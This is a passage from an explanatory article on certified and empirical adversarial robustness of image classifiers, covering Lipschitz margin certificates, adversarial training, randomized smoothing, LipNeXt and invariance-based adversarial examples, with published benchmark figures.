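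Researchers call a classifier Lipschitz when its score function is Lipschitz. The standard networks discussed earlier are Lipschitz, but attention layers, the main component of the transformers behind language models, are not. An attention layer multiplies its input by weights that it computes from the same input. Its slope, like that of x², can therefore grow without limit as the input grows, but it stays bounded if the inputs are bounded.

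### Turning the margin into a safe radius

The Lipschitz constant of the score function F gives a certificate that the predicted label is stable near an input x. Let L be this constant under the ℓ2 norm, and let y be the predicted class at x. If the input moves by a distance r, the score vector moves by at most Lr. The label changes only if some other score F_j reaches F_y.

For a score movement of a given length s, the gap between F_y and F_j closes fastest if F_y falls by some amount t, F_j rises by the same t, and the other scores stay put. The length of that movement is s = √(t² + t²) = √2·t, and the gap shrinks by 2t, which is √2·s. An input change of size r therefore closes the gap by at most √2·L·r. The label can't change as long as this is less than the margin, that is, as long as

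r < margin / (√2·L)

If both distances use the ℓ∞ norm, the √2 becomes 2, because both scores can then move by the full Lr.

We can check the formula on the threshold classifier from the first section, whose scores are x and 1 − x. When x moves by r, both scores move by r, so the list of scores moves by √2·r, and L = √2. The certificate is therefore half the margin, which is 0.30 at x = 0.80 and 0.02 at x = 0.52. These values equal the local robust radii, but for most classifiers the certificate is only a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary.

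*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) made early use of this relation between margins and Lipschitz constants to certify large networks. Once L is known, certifying a new input takes almost no extra computation, because the network computes the scores anyway, but it is difficult to find a useful value of L.

### Multiplying the layers of AlexNet

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had already described a way to bound L. A network applies its layers one after another, so if the first layer magnifies any change by at most L₁, the second by at most L₂, and so on, the whole network magnifies it by at most L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

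Most layers multiply their input by a weight matrix W, add a constant and apply ReLU. Such a layer magnifies changes in its input by at most the operator norm of W, because adding a constant moves all points equally and ReLU never pushes two numbers further apart. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small patch, doesn't magnify changes. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the image, and Szegedy and colleagues calculate its norm with a Fourier transform. They list a bound for each of AlexNet's eight weight layers. The running product of these bounds, shown in the last column, isn't in their paper.

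| Layer of AlexNet | Bound | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

With L at about 790,000 and a margin of 10, the certificate is 10/(√2 × 790,000), or about 0.000009. On a 0–1 scale, changing one colour value of one pixel by a single step out of 255 moves an image by about 0.004, more than 400 times as far. The certificate therefore covers no other 8-bit image. The average distortion of the adversarial examples for AlexNet corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 2.5 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. If a photograph had a margin of 10 and an adversarial example at that distance, the layer analysis and the example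 together would show only that the true radius is between 0.000009 and 2.5.

Szegedy and colleagues note that these are upper bounds, so large values don't prove that adversarial examples exist. The figure of 790,000 is therefore consistent with the instability in their experiments but doesn't demonstrate it. They also say that small bounds guarantee that there are no adversarial examples, which is true only if the bounds are small compared with the margin.

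The product also leaves out AlexNet's normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them. The paper treats such a layer as dividing its input x by (c + ‖x‖²)^γ, where c is a small positive constant and γ lies between 0.5 and 1. When x is close to 0, the layer magnifies changes by a factor of up to c^(−γ). With γ = 0.5, each such layer would multiply the bound by 10 if c = 0.01 and leave it unchanged if c = 1. The table has no row for this factor, so 790,000, the product of the weight layers' bounds, is not necessarily an upper bound for all of AlexNet.

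### Why the product is too high

The product of the layers' bounds equals the true Lipschitz constant only if the change each layer magnifies most comes out in the direction the next layer magnifies most, which rarely happens. Suppose one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. ReLU units widen the gap between the product and the true constant by switching off some of the coordinates through which a change could pass.

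Scaman and Virmaux measured the overestimate on networks with only two inputs and 20 units per layer, which are small enough that searching a fine grid of inputs comes close to the true L. They also tried their own refined bound, which treats neighbouring layers in pairs.

| Number of layers | Product of layer bounds | Refined bound | L from grid search | Product ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
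| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

As depth increased from four layers to ten, the true Lipschitz constant less than tripled, while the product of the layer bounds rose almost 600-fold. Most of a deep network's apparent steepness can therefore come from how it is calculated.

For realistic networks, a grid search is impossible and the uncertainty is larger. For a ten-layer network trained on MNIST, Scaman and Virmaux could place L only between about 108 and 4.5 million. When they repeated the AlexNet calculation with different trained weights, the product was about 36 million and an approximate version of their refined bound was about 5.5 million. They did not determine whether either figure is close to the true value of L.

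Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a partial answer for the convolutional part of AlexNet, without the fully connected layers. Their theoretical bound was about 1,000 times as large as the largest local value they found numerically, which was about 1,000 times as large as the ratios they measured on ImageNet photographs. Their figures are squares of L as defined here, so each gap is about 30-fold in terms of L. The second gap resembles the earlier difference between adversarial changes and random noise.

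### Why L is hard to compute exactly

A ReLU network is linear in each region of inputs where the same units stay on and the rest stay off. Finding the Lipschitz constant L means finding the steepest region. A network with 100 ReLU units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) on-off patterns, though many may not occur for any input. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing L is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, so no method can compute it for all such networks in time that grows only polynomially with their size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

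*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan, 2020) shows that even a good estimate of the constant is hard to compute in general. It also gives an exact method for ReLU networks with a single output, under the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. The method solves an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, which can take extremely long as the network grows.

Automatic differentiation, the standard way for software to compute gradients, can also give wrong gradients at the kinks. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) always equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But software commonly takes the slope of max(0, x) at x = 0 to be 0, and then it computes a slope of 0 for the whole expression at that point.

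A certificate needs an upper bound on L. If the estimate of L is too low, the certified radius is too large and may cover inputs with a different label. Trying many inputs and taking the steepest slope gives only a lower bound, so it can't be used for a certificate. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, the usual way of computing a matrix's operator norm, has the same problem. It approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early may produce a radius that is too large to be safe.

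### Local bounds

Even the exact global constant would often give a poor certificate. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, point out that the scores of an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between them. The global constant is the slope at the sharpest transition, and the certificate uses it for every input, including those far from that transition.

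Their bound therefore uses only the slopes near x. Let c be the predicted class and j any other class. Choose a radius R and find the largest value of ‖∇F_c − ∇F_j‖ in the ball of radius R around x, where ∇ is the gradient. This is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two scores can close within the ball. Dividing the gap at x by that rate gives a radius for class j, and the smallest such radius over all the other classes is safe as long as it is no larger than R. In one formula,

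safe radius = min { R, min over j of (F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / max ‖∇F_c − ∇F_j‖ }

The safe radius cannot exceed R. A larger R raises this limit, but the larger ball may include steeper slopes, which increase the rate. Hein and Andriushchenko search for the R that gives the largest safe radius.

For example, take a classifier whose two scores are the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and 1 minus the sigmoid. Its decision boundary is at 0. At x = 10, the margin between the scores is almost 1. The margin changes fastest at the boundary, at a rate of 0.5, so the global certificate is about 1/0.5 = 2. The local bound is largest when R is about 7.4. The margin's slope is at most about 0.13 between 2.6 and 17.4, which gives a safe radius of about 7.4, much closer to the true distance of 10 from the boundary.

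Hein and Andriushchenko's bound also improves on margin/(√2·L) by using the difference between two gradients. When all the scores rise together, their order doesn't change, but the shared rise still counts toward L. For example, adding 1,000x to both scores of the threshold classifier raises L from 1.4 to about 1,414 and shrinks the global certificate a thousandfold, while the gap between the scores, the labels and Hein and Andriushchenko's bound stay the same. For linear classifiers, their bound equals the exact distance to the boundary.

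Hein and Andriushchenko tested the bound on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Because their theorem requires smooth scores, they replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation. They compared the local guarantees with those from a global constant calculated layer by layer. Depending on the training method, the global guarantee averaged between 21% and 69% of the local one on MNIST, and between 13% and 24% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. The local guarantee was therefore up to about eight times as large. But the computation it requires grows quickly with the number of layers, and Hein and Andriushchenko called tight bounds for deep networks a major open problem.

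A loose guarantee can also rank models in the wrong order. Hein and Andriushchenko trained kernel classifiers, which label an image by comparing it with the training images, and measured the average guaranteed radius and the average size of the change that an attack needed. With a standard training penalty, the guaranteed radius was 0.058 and the attack needed a change of 1.91. With a new penalty on the differences between the scores' gradients, the guaranteed radius fell to 0.045 but the attack needed a change of 3.12, so the two measures rank the classifiers in opposite orders. Both guaranteed radii are less than a thirtieth of the change that the attack needed, so they are not good evidence about which classifier is more stable.

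For neural networks on MNIST, the new penalty improved the guarantees and the resistance to attack, with similar or better accuracy. Results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. Hein and Andriushchenko illustrate the effect with an image of a 1. An ℓ2 perturbation of 1.2 or less changed the predictions of networks trained with weight decay or dropout, although the image was still clearly a 1. Changing the prediction of the network trained with the new penalty took a perturbation of 2.6. By then the image lay between a 1 and an 8, and Hein and Andriushchenko considered the network's prediction of 8 correct.

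Local bounds are also easier to compute in some cases. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) calculate upper bounds with semidefinite programming, a form of optimization over matrices. This becomes unmanageable for networks with hundreds of ReLU units, so they construct a smaller network that gives exactly the same outputs near the input. They can do this because a unit that stays on or off throughout the neighbourhood acts as a fixed linear function there and needn't remain a separate unit.

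### Why L means nothing without the margin

A classifier's Lipschitz constant L can shrink without the classifier becoming more stable. For example, dividing all its scores by 1,000 also divides L by 1,000, but every label and every input's distance to the decision boundary stay the same. The certificate doesn't change either, because it depends only on the ratio of the margin to L, and the margin also shrinks by a factor of 1,000.

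Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use this to show that any network with a finite L can be converted into one with L of at most 1. Dividing AlexNet's scores by 792,792 would do this, if we ignore the normalization layers. The margin of 10 would shrink to about 0.0000126, but the certificate would still be about 0.000009. Readers therefore can't judge a classifier's stability from a reported Lipschitz constant, whether it is 1 or a million, unless the report also gives the margins.

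A large margin doesn't guarantee a large stable radius if L is also large. Brau and colleagues plot how the margin changes around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In ResNet-56, an ordinary network, a margin of 10.2 falls to 0 within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, so L is at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or about 100, by the certificate formula. The other network, designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image. Its certificate is the margin divided by √2, so its margin is only about 0.34, a thirtieth of ResNet-56's.

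A classifier's confidence has the same weakness. Classifiers usually convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends on the differences between scores. With two classes, a margin of 10 gives a confidence of 99.995%. Dividing the scores by 1,000 reduces the margin to 0.01 and the confidence to 50.2%, but doesn't move the decision boundary.

The choice of scale also explains a disagreement about whether a small L limits what a classifier can learn. Lassance and colleagues argue that it does, using networks that output 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. If two training images of different classes are 0.2 apart under the ℓ∞ norm, the outputs must change by 1 over that distance, so L must be at least 5. For the data sets they examined, they conclude that training error can't reach zero unless L is large, for example above 4.

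In reply to this kind of argument, Béthune and colleagues say that a classifier only needs to put its scores in the right order, not output exactly 0 and 1. They prove that a function with L = 1 can reproduce the decision boundary of essentially any two-class classifier. They also trained a network with L limited to 1 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with randomly assigned labels, and it reached 99.96% accuracy on the training images. Such a network can't reduce the usual training loss to zero, because this would require margins to grow without limit, and they suggest that this is why people think it less capable. Both arguments are sound, but Lassance and colleagues' is about exact outputs rather than labels. The small L also doesn't create stability, since a classifier that gives different labels to images 0.2 apart must change its label somewhere between them.

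For a given decision boundary between two classes, the signed distance to the boundary is the score function with L = 1 that makes the certificate exact. It is the distance to the boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other. Its slope is 1 almost everywhere, so its absolute value is the safe radius. Béthune and colleagues show that the signed distance to the boundary of the most accurate possible classifier gives the largest certificates of any classifier with that accuracy. Nobody can write this function down because that boundary is unknown, but it is the ideal against which to judge a network with L = 1.

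Rescaling a classifier's scores is harmless only because its label depends on their order. In regression, the output is the answer, so dividing it by 1,000 would turn a correct prediction of 5 metres into 5 millimetres.

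## How much stability can be guaranteed in image classifiers today?

A margin certificate is useful only if the network's Lipschitz constant is known and its margins are large by comparison, and ordinary training doesn't ensure either. Brau and colleagues compare three ways to make a classifier more stable. Adversarial training makes attacks less successful but doesn't guarantee stability. Randomized smoothing gives a certificate that holds with high probability. Networks built from 1-Lipschitz layers (layers that never magnify a change) give a certificate that holds with certainty. Formal verification can prove that a trained network is stable at an input, but it doesn't make the network more stable and is slow for large networks.

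Most of the results below are for CIFAR-10, whose images have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Radii are for colour values scaled to 0–1, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8 steps on the original 0–255 scale.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst losses near those images:

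minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max { loss(f_θ(x + r), y) : ‖r‖ ≤ ε }

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. Each training step first searches for a harmful change r. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and moves any colour value that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image.

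In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) trained a small network, ResNet-18, with and without this method. Their adversarial training used a radius of 8/255 and ten search steps of about 2/255 each. They then attacked both versions with the same algorithm.

| ℓ∞ radius of the attack | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 94.4% | 84.6% |
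| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4/255 | 0% | 68.9% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 49.1% |

Adversarial training lowered this network's clean accuracy by about 10 points, but the ordinary network was useless at 4/255. The adversarially trained network kept some protection beyond its training radius of 8/255, and still classified 12% of the images correctly at 16/255.

None of these figures is a guarantee, because the search may miss the worst change. Training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst loss, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The bound can be very loose. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used attacks adapted to a defence to reduce its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 from a reported 62% to 11%. An earlier version of their report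 understated the defence's robust accuracy because a bug made the changes ten times as large as the limit.

### The highest accuracy under attack

The *RobustBench* leaderboard reduces such errors by testing every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its organisers also invite attacks designed for particular models, because a defence could be tuned to withstand only AutoAttack.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 models on this leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The best model, a network that Amini and colleagues modified in 2024, has an accuracy of 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images. Before the modification, it scored 73.71% under attack, with almost the same clean accuracy.

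The extra 1.57 points are less certain than the rest. Amini and colleagues replace each internal value that lies close to its average with the average, which blocks small changes. This also makes the slope zero there, so an attack that follows gradients gets no information, as they acknowledge. They designed an attack to get around this problem but report its results only for ResNet-18, a small network, where most of the improvement remained. An attack that uses no gradients gave a similar result on the same network. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still gave the state of the art as 74%, which matches the unmodified network.

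Bartoldson and colleagues trained that network on 300 million images from a generative model, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They fitted a curve that predicts accuracy under attack from the amount of computation. According to Brau and colleagues, the curve levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the network's training used.

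Bunzel's main concern is that robust models lose clean accuracy, which papers on these models seldom compare with that of ordinary models. The record holder's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which reaches 99.5%. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss was 7.6 points.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

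Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, records the predicted label, and repeats this thousands of times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

Let p_A be the probability of the most common label under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's label can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

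safe radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the safe radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula works because the distribution of noisy copies around x overlaps heavily with the distribution around a nearby image x′, so the label probabilities can't change abruptly, even if the underlying classifier's output does. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹ of a label's probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, which is 2 in the example. Φ⁻¹(p_A) therefore falls from 1.28 by at most 2 per unit of distance, and Φ⁻¹(p_B) rises from −1.28 no faster, so the two can't meet before a distance of 0.64. The margin certificate uses the same argument, but with different scores in place of these Φ⁻¹ values.

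More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities but also hides more of the image, so the underlying classifier usually needs training on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the effect of this training in a comparison that uses Laplace noise, which suits the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). At an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one earlier smoothing method had a certified accuracy of 10.6% without noisy training images, about as good as guessing among ten classes, and 55.7% with them.

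In practice, nobody knows p_A exactly, so the program estimates a lower bound from the sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.23. If 10,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.60, so ten times the computation extends it by only 30%.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) object to smoothing's small chance of a false certificate and to the amount of computation it needs. That chance is usually kept below 0.1%, but they consider even this too high for security-critical uses. Certifying one image takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs of the network, so most studies test no more than 1,000 images. The Laplace-bridged method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a local linear approximation of the network, which makes certification almost ten times as fast.

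### Keeping L at 1 without flattening the function

If every layer of a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. A single forward pass then gives the certified radius, which is the margin between the top two class scores divided by √2.

Making all the weights small enough keeps L below 1, but it also flattens the scores. If each of 32 layers shrinks the difference between a cat and a dog by 10%, only about 3% of it (0.9³²) remains after the last layer. The certificate is still valid, but it is calculated with a slope of 1 when the true slope is about 0.03, so the certified radius is about 30 times too small.

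A weight matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, which means that it only rotates or reflects its input. Orthogonal matrices preserve every distance, so the product of their bounds is exact.

Orthogonal matrices alone would amount to a single rotation, which can separate classes no better than a linear classifier, so the network also needs a nonlinear activation. The usual choice, ReLU, has a slope of zero for all negative numbers, which flattens part of the input space. The absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0 and preserves the length of a vector. It folds the input space by giving pairs such as 3 and −3 the same output, and a classifier needs some folding to give distant inputs the same label.

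LipNeXt, an architecture Hu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, takes the absolute value of three quarters of the coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. An older activation, MinMax, sorts numbers in pairs, so (2, 5) becomes (5, 2). Hu and colleagues show that MinMax is the same as rotating each pair by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back.

Brau and colleagues cite a proof that networks with sorting activations can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output without exceeding the function's Lipschitz constant. The proof uses the ℓ∞ norm and may not carry over to the ℓ2 norm used for these certificates. A more recent result covers ReLU networks whose layers add their output to their input, so ReLU is not ruled out.

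### How LipNeXt stays orthogonal

An ordinary training step adds a correction to W, so W does not stay orthogonal. Some earlier methods penalise the difference between WᵀW and I, which leaves W only approximately orthogonal. Others calculate an orthogonal W from unrestricted parameters, which adds computation to every training step.

Hu and colleagues instead multiply W by a small rotation at each step, which keeps W orthogonal because the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. The rotation is exp(A), where A is a matrix derived from the gradient that satisfies Aᵀ = −A. Computing exp(A) exactly is slow, so they approximate it with I + A + A²/2, which is usually close enough because the steps are small, and they add terms for larger steps. The approximation errors accumulate, so after each pass through the training data they replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

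The network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels, which image classifiers normally do with convolutions. Assuming that the image wraps around at the edges, Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel (one grid of values) preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the grid and possibly flips the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts one sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of four directions, and orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

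LipNeXt also has no attention layers, which aren't Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

The training loss must also reward large margins. Certifying a radius of 108/255 requires a margin of √2 × 108/255, or about 0.60. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the two radii they report, with a training radius 1.5 times the test radius.

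### LipNeXt's results

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 radii. BRONet is a strong 1-Lipschitz network from 2025. "Generated data" means extra training images from a diffusion model.

| Model | Parameters | Generated data | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
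| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Among models of similar size trained without generated data, LipNeXt's advantage over BRONet grows with the radius, from 0.6 to 3.4 points. With generated data, the largest LipNeXt has more than seven times as many parameters as BRONet. Its clean accuracy is 5.5 points higher, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 is only 1.3 points higher. Generated data made a much bigger difference at that radius, raising the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 11.6 points.

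For ImageNet, the two radii need separate comparisons.

| Model | Parameters | Generated data | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

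Hu and colleagues report gains in certified accuracy of 8 points at radius 1 and 3 points at 36/255. The 8-point gain is over a model about a fortieth of the size, and the 3-point gain shrinks to 0.5 points against the BRONet trained with generated data. The new finding is that a 1-Lipschitz network keeps improving at this scale. In a smaller experiment with 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as they made the layers four times as wide.

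The radii are small. An ℓ2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, alters each colour value by less than a tenth of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, and a change of 1 alters each by about two thirds of a step.

LipNeXt has the highest results for deterministic certificates in these comparisons, except that an older network called AOL has a higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 without generated data. AOL's certified accuracy there is 49.0%, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. Hu and colleagues' tables don't include randomized smoothing, for which 1 is a common ImageNet radius, so 22.4% is not a record for all kinds of certificate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) describes smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading approaches for ℓ2 changes.

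A deterministic certificate also depends on correct software. Brau and colleagues report that a certifier for an earlier Lipschitz method marked 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Some of those certificates were wrong, because adversarial examples within that radius existed for more than the remaining 1.58% of images. They also warn that LipNeXt is trained with low-precision arithmetic, so rounding may move its Lipschitz constant L away from 1. If each of 32 layers stretched some direction by 0.1%, L could reach 1.03, and the certified radii would be about 3% too large.

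### Comparing attacked and certified accuracy

The 75.28% accuracy under attack and the 55.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 are not comparable, because the first uses the ℓ∞ norm and the second uses the ℓ2 norm. If all 3,072 values of an image change by 8/255, the ℓ2 distance is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius that large to cover the whole ℓ∞ ball. The certified radius of 108/255 is only about 0.42, which covers an ℓ∞ radius of just under 2/255. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers*, converting the ℓ2 certificates of randomized smoothing in this way has produced state-of-the-art certified accuracy for ℓ∞ changes.

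A fairer comparison uses the ℓ2 norm for both. Amini and colleagues report 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in *RobustBench*'s ℓ2 category, at a radius of 0.5. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8%, 31 points lower, even though its radius is only 0.42.

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Because the two figures here come from different networks, the gap between them doesn't show how much the attacked network's accuracy under attack overstates its true robust accuracy. That network has no certificate, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 87.28%.

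LipNeXt's largest CIFAR-10 model classifies 92.7% of the test images correctly and certifies 55.8% at a radius of 108/255. For the 36.9% that it classifies correctly but doesn't certify, either an adversarial example exists within that radius or the certificate underestimates the distance to the decision boundary. Certified accuracy alone can't distinguish the two cases.

For the record holder at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack is more informative. AutoAttack found adversarial examples for about 18% of the test images, so the network is certainly unstable on those images. This doesn't rule out another classifier that is both accurate and stable on them.

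Results on training images give some reason to think such classifiers exist. Amini and colleagues attacked a large adversarially trained network, RaWideResNet, at the same radius. Its accuracy on training images was 99.2% without the attack and 93.4% under it, compared with 93.3% and 73.9% on test images. The network can fit known images accurately and resist this attack on most of them, but much of the resistance doesn't carry over to new images.

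More data narrows that gap slowly. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. This suggests that data and training at least partly limit current classifiers. However, success on a finite training set can't prove that one classifier could be accurate and stable on all natural images. The predicted plateau of 90% is extrapolated to a billion times the computation anyone has used, so it doesn't prove that such a classifier is impossible.

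## Can a classifier be stable and still not robust?

A constant classifier, which returns the same label for every input, is perfectly stable but useless. Researchers usually rule it out by measuring robust accuracy instead of stability alone. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a constant classifier has a robust accuracy of only 10%.

Robust accuracy checks correctness only at the original inputs and assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball of radius ε. If the correct label changes somewhere inside the ball, a classifier that keeps its answer there is wrong but still counts as correct and stable. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call an input deliberately changed to cause this error an invariance-based adversarial example. In the adversarial examples of the earlier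 sections, the model's answer changes although the correct label doesn't.

### Two classifiers that ignore too much

Jacobsen and colleagues start with an artificial task in 500 dimensions. Every point lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which one. Their classifier measures the distance from the centre but leaves out 10 of the 500 coordinates. These contribute about 2% of the squared distance, so its accuracy on test points is close to 100%.

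An attacker can still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the 10 ignored coordinates, which leaves the classifier's output exactly the same. For a typical point, this takes an ℓ2 change of about 0.7. The attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere, shrink its visible coordinates and enlarge its ignored ones, so that it stays on the outer sphere but the classifier places it on the inner one. A test that checks only for changed predictions would detect the second fault but miss the first.

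Another of their examples is an MNIST classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before passing the image to a network. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding barely affects accuracy and cancels most changes smaller than 0.5. But it also erases a stroke drawn at a brightness of 0.49, which a person can see easily. So two images that people read as a 1 and a 4 can become identical after rounding.

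### Editing digits until people read them differently

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for the same fault in networks trained to be stable (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020). They used MNIST because it was the only image data set on which networks were stable at large radii.

Their program takes a test image, such as an 8, and searches the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations and shifts that don't alter the digit. It then makes the 8 as similar to that match as a set limit allows. One limit was on the number of pixels changed (the ℓ0 measure), and successful edits changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels. The other was on how much any single pixel could change (the ℓ∞ measure). One of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand.

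Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unedited. An edit succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

| Limit on the edit | Success rate of the program | Success rate by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 55% may be too high. Tramèr and colleagues also report that people kept the original label on 34 of the 100 images and reached no agreement on 18, which, added to 55 successes, makes 107 images. Jacobsen and colleagues appear to describe the same study, but their text gives 48 successes, which brings the total to 100. Their text also gives 14 successes instead of 21 for the program's edits at radius 0.3.

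Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had edited within this radius, the network returned the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. A network that never changed its answer would get almost exactly these results, because people changed their labels on 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

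The certificate's proof is correct, so the network is as stable as its developers claimed. The mistake is to assume that every image within a radius of 0.4 shows the same digit. Within that radius, a white stroke can fade to 0.6 and a black background can brighten to 0.4. At a radius of 0.5, any image can become a uniform grey, so no classifier could be both correct and stable on two different digits.

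Tramèr and colleagues also claim that training for stability makes this fault worse. They compared networks on the edited images that people had relabelled.

| Limit on the edit | Agreement with people: ordinary network | Adversarially trained at ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | Binary-ABS, another classifier built for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
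| ℓ∞ radius 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

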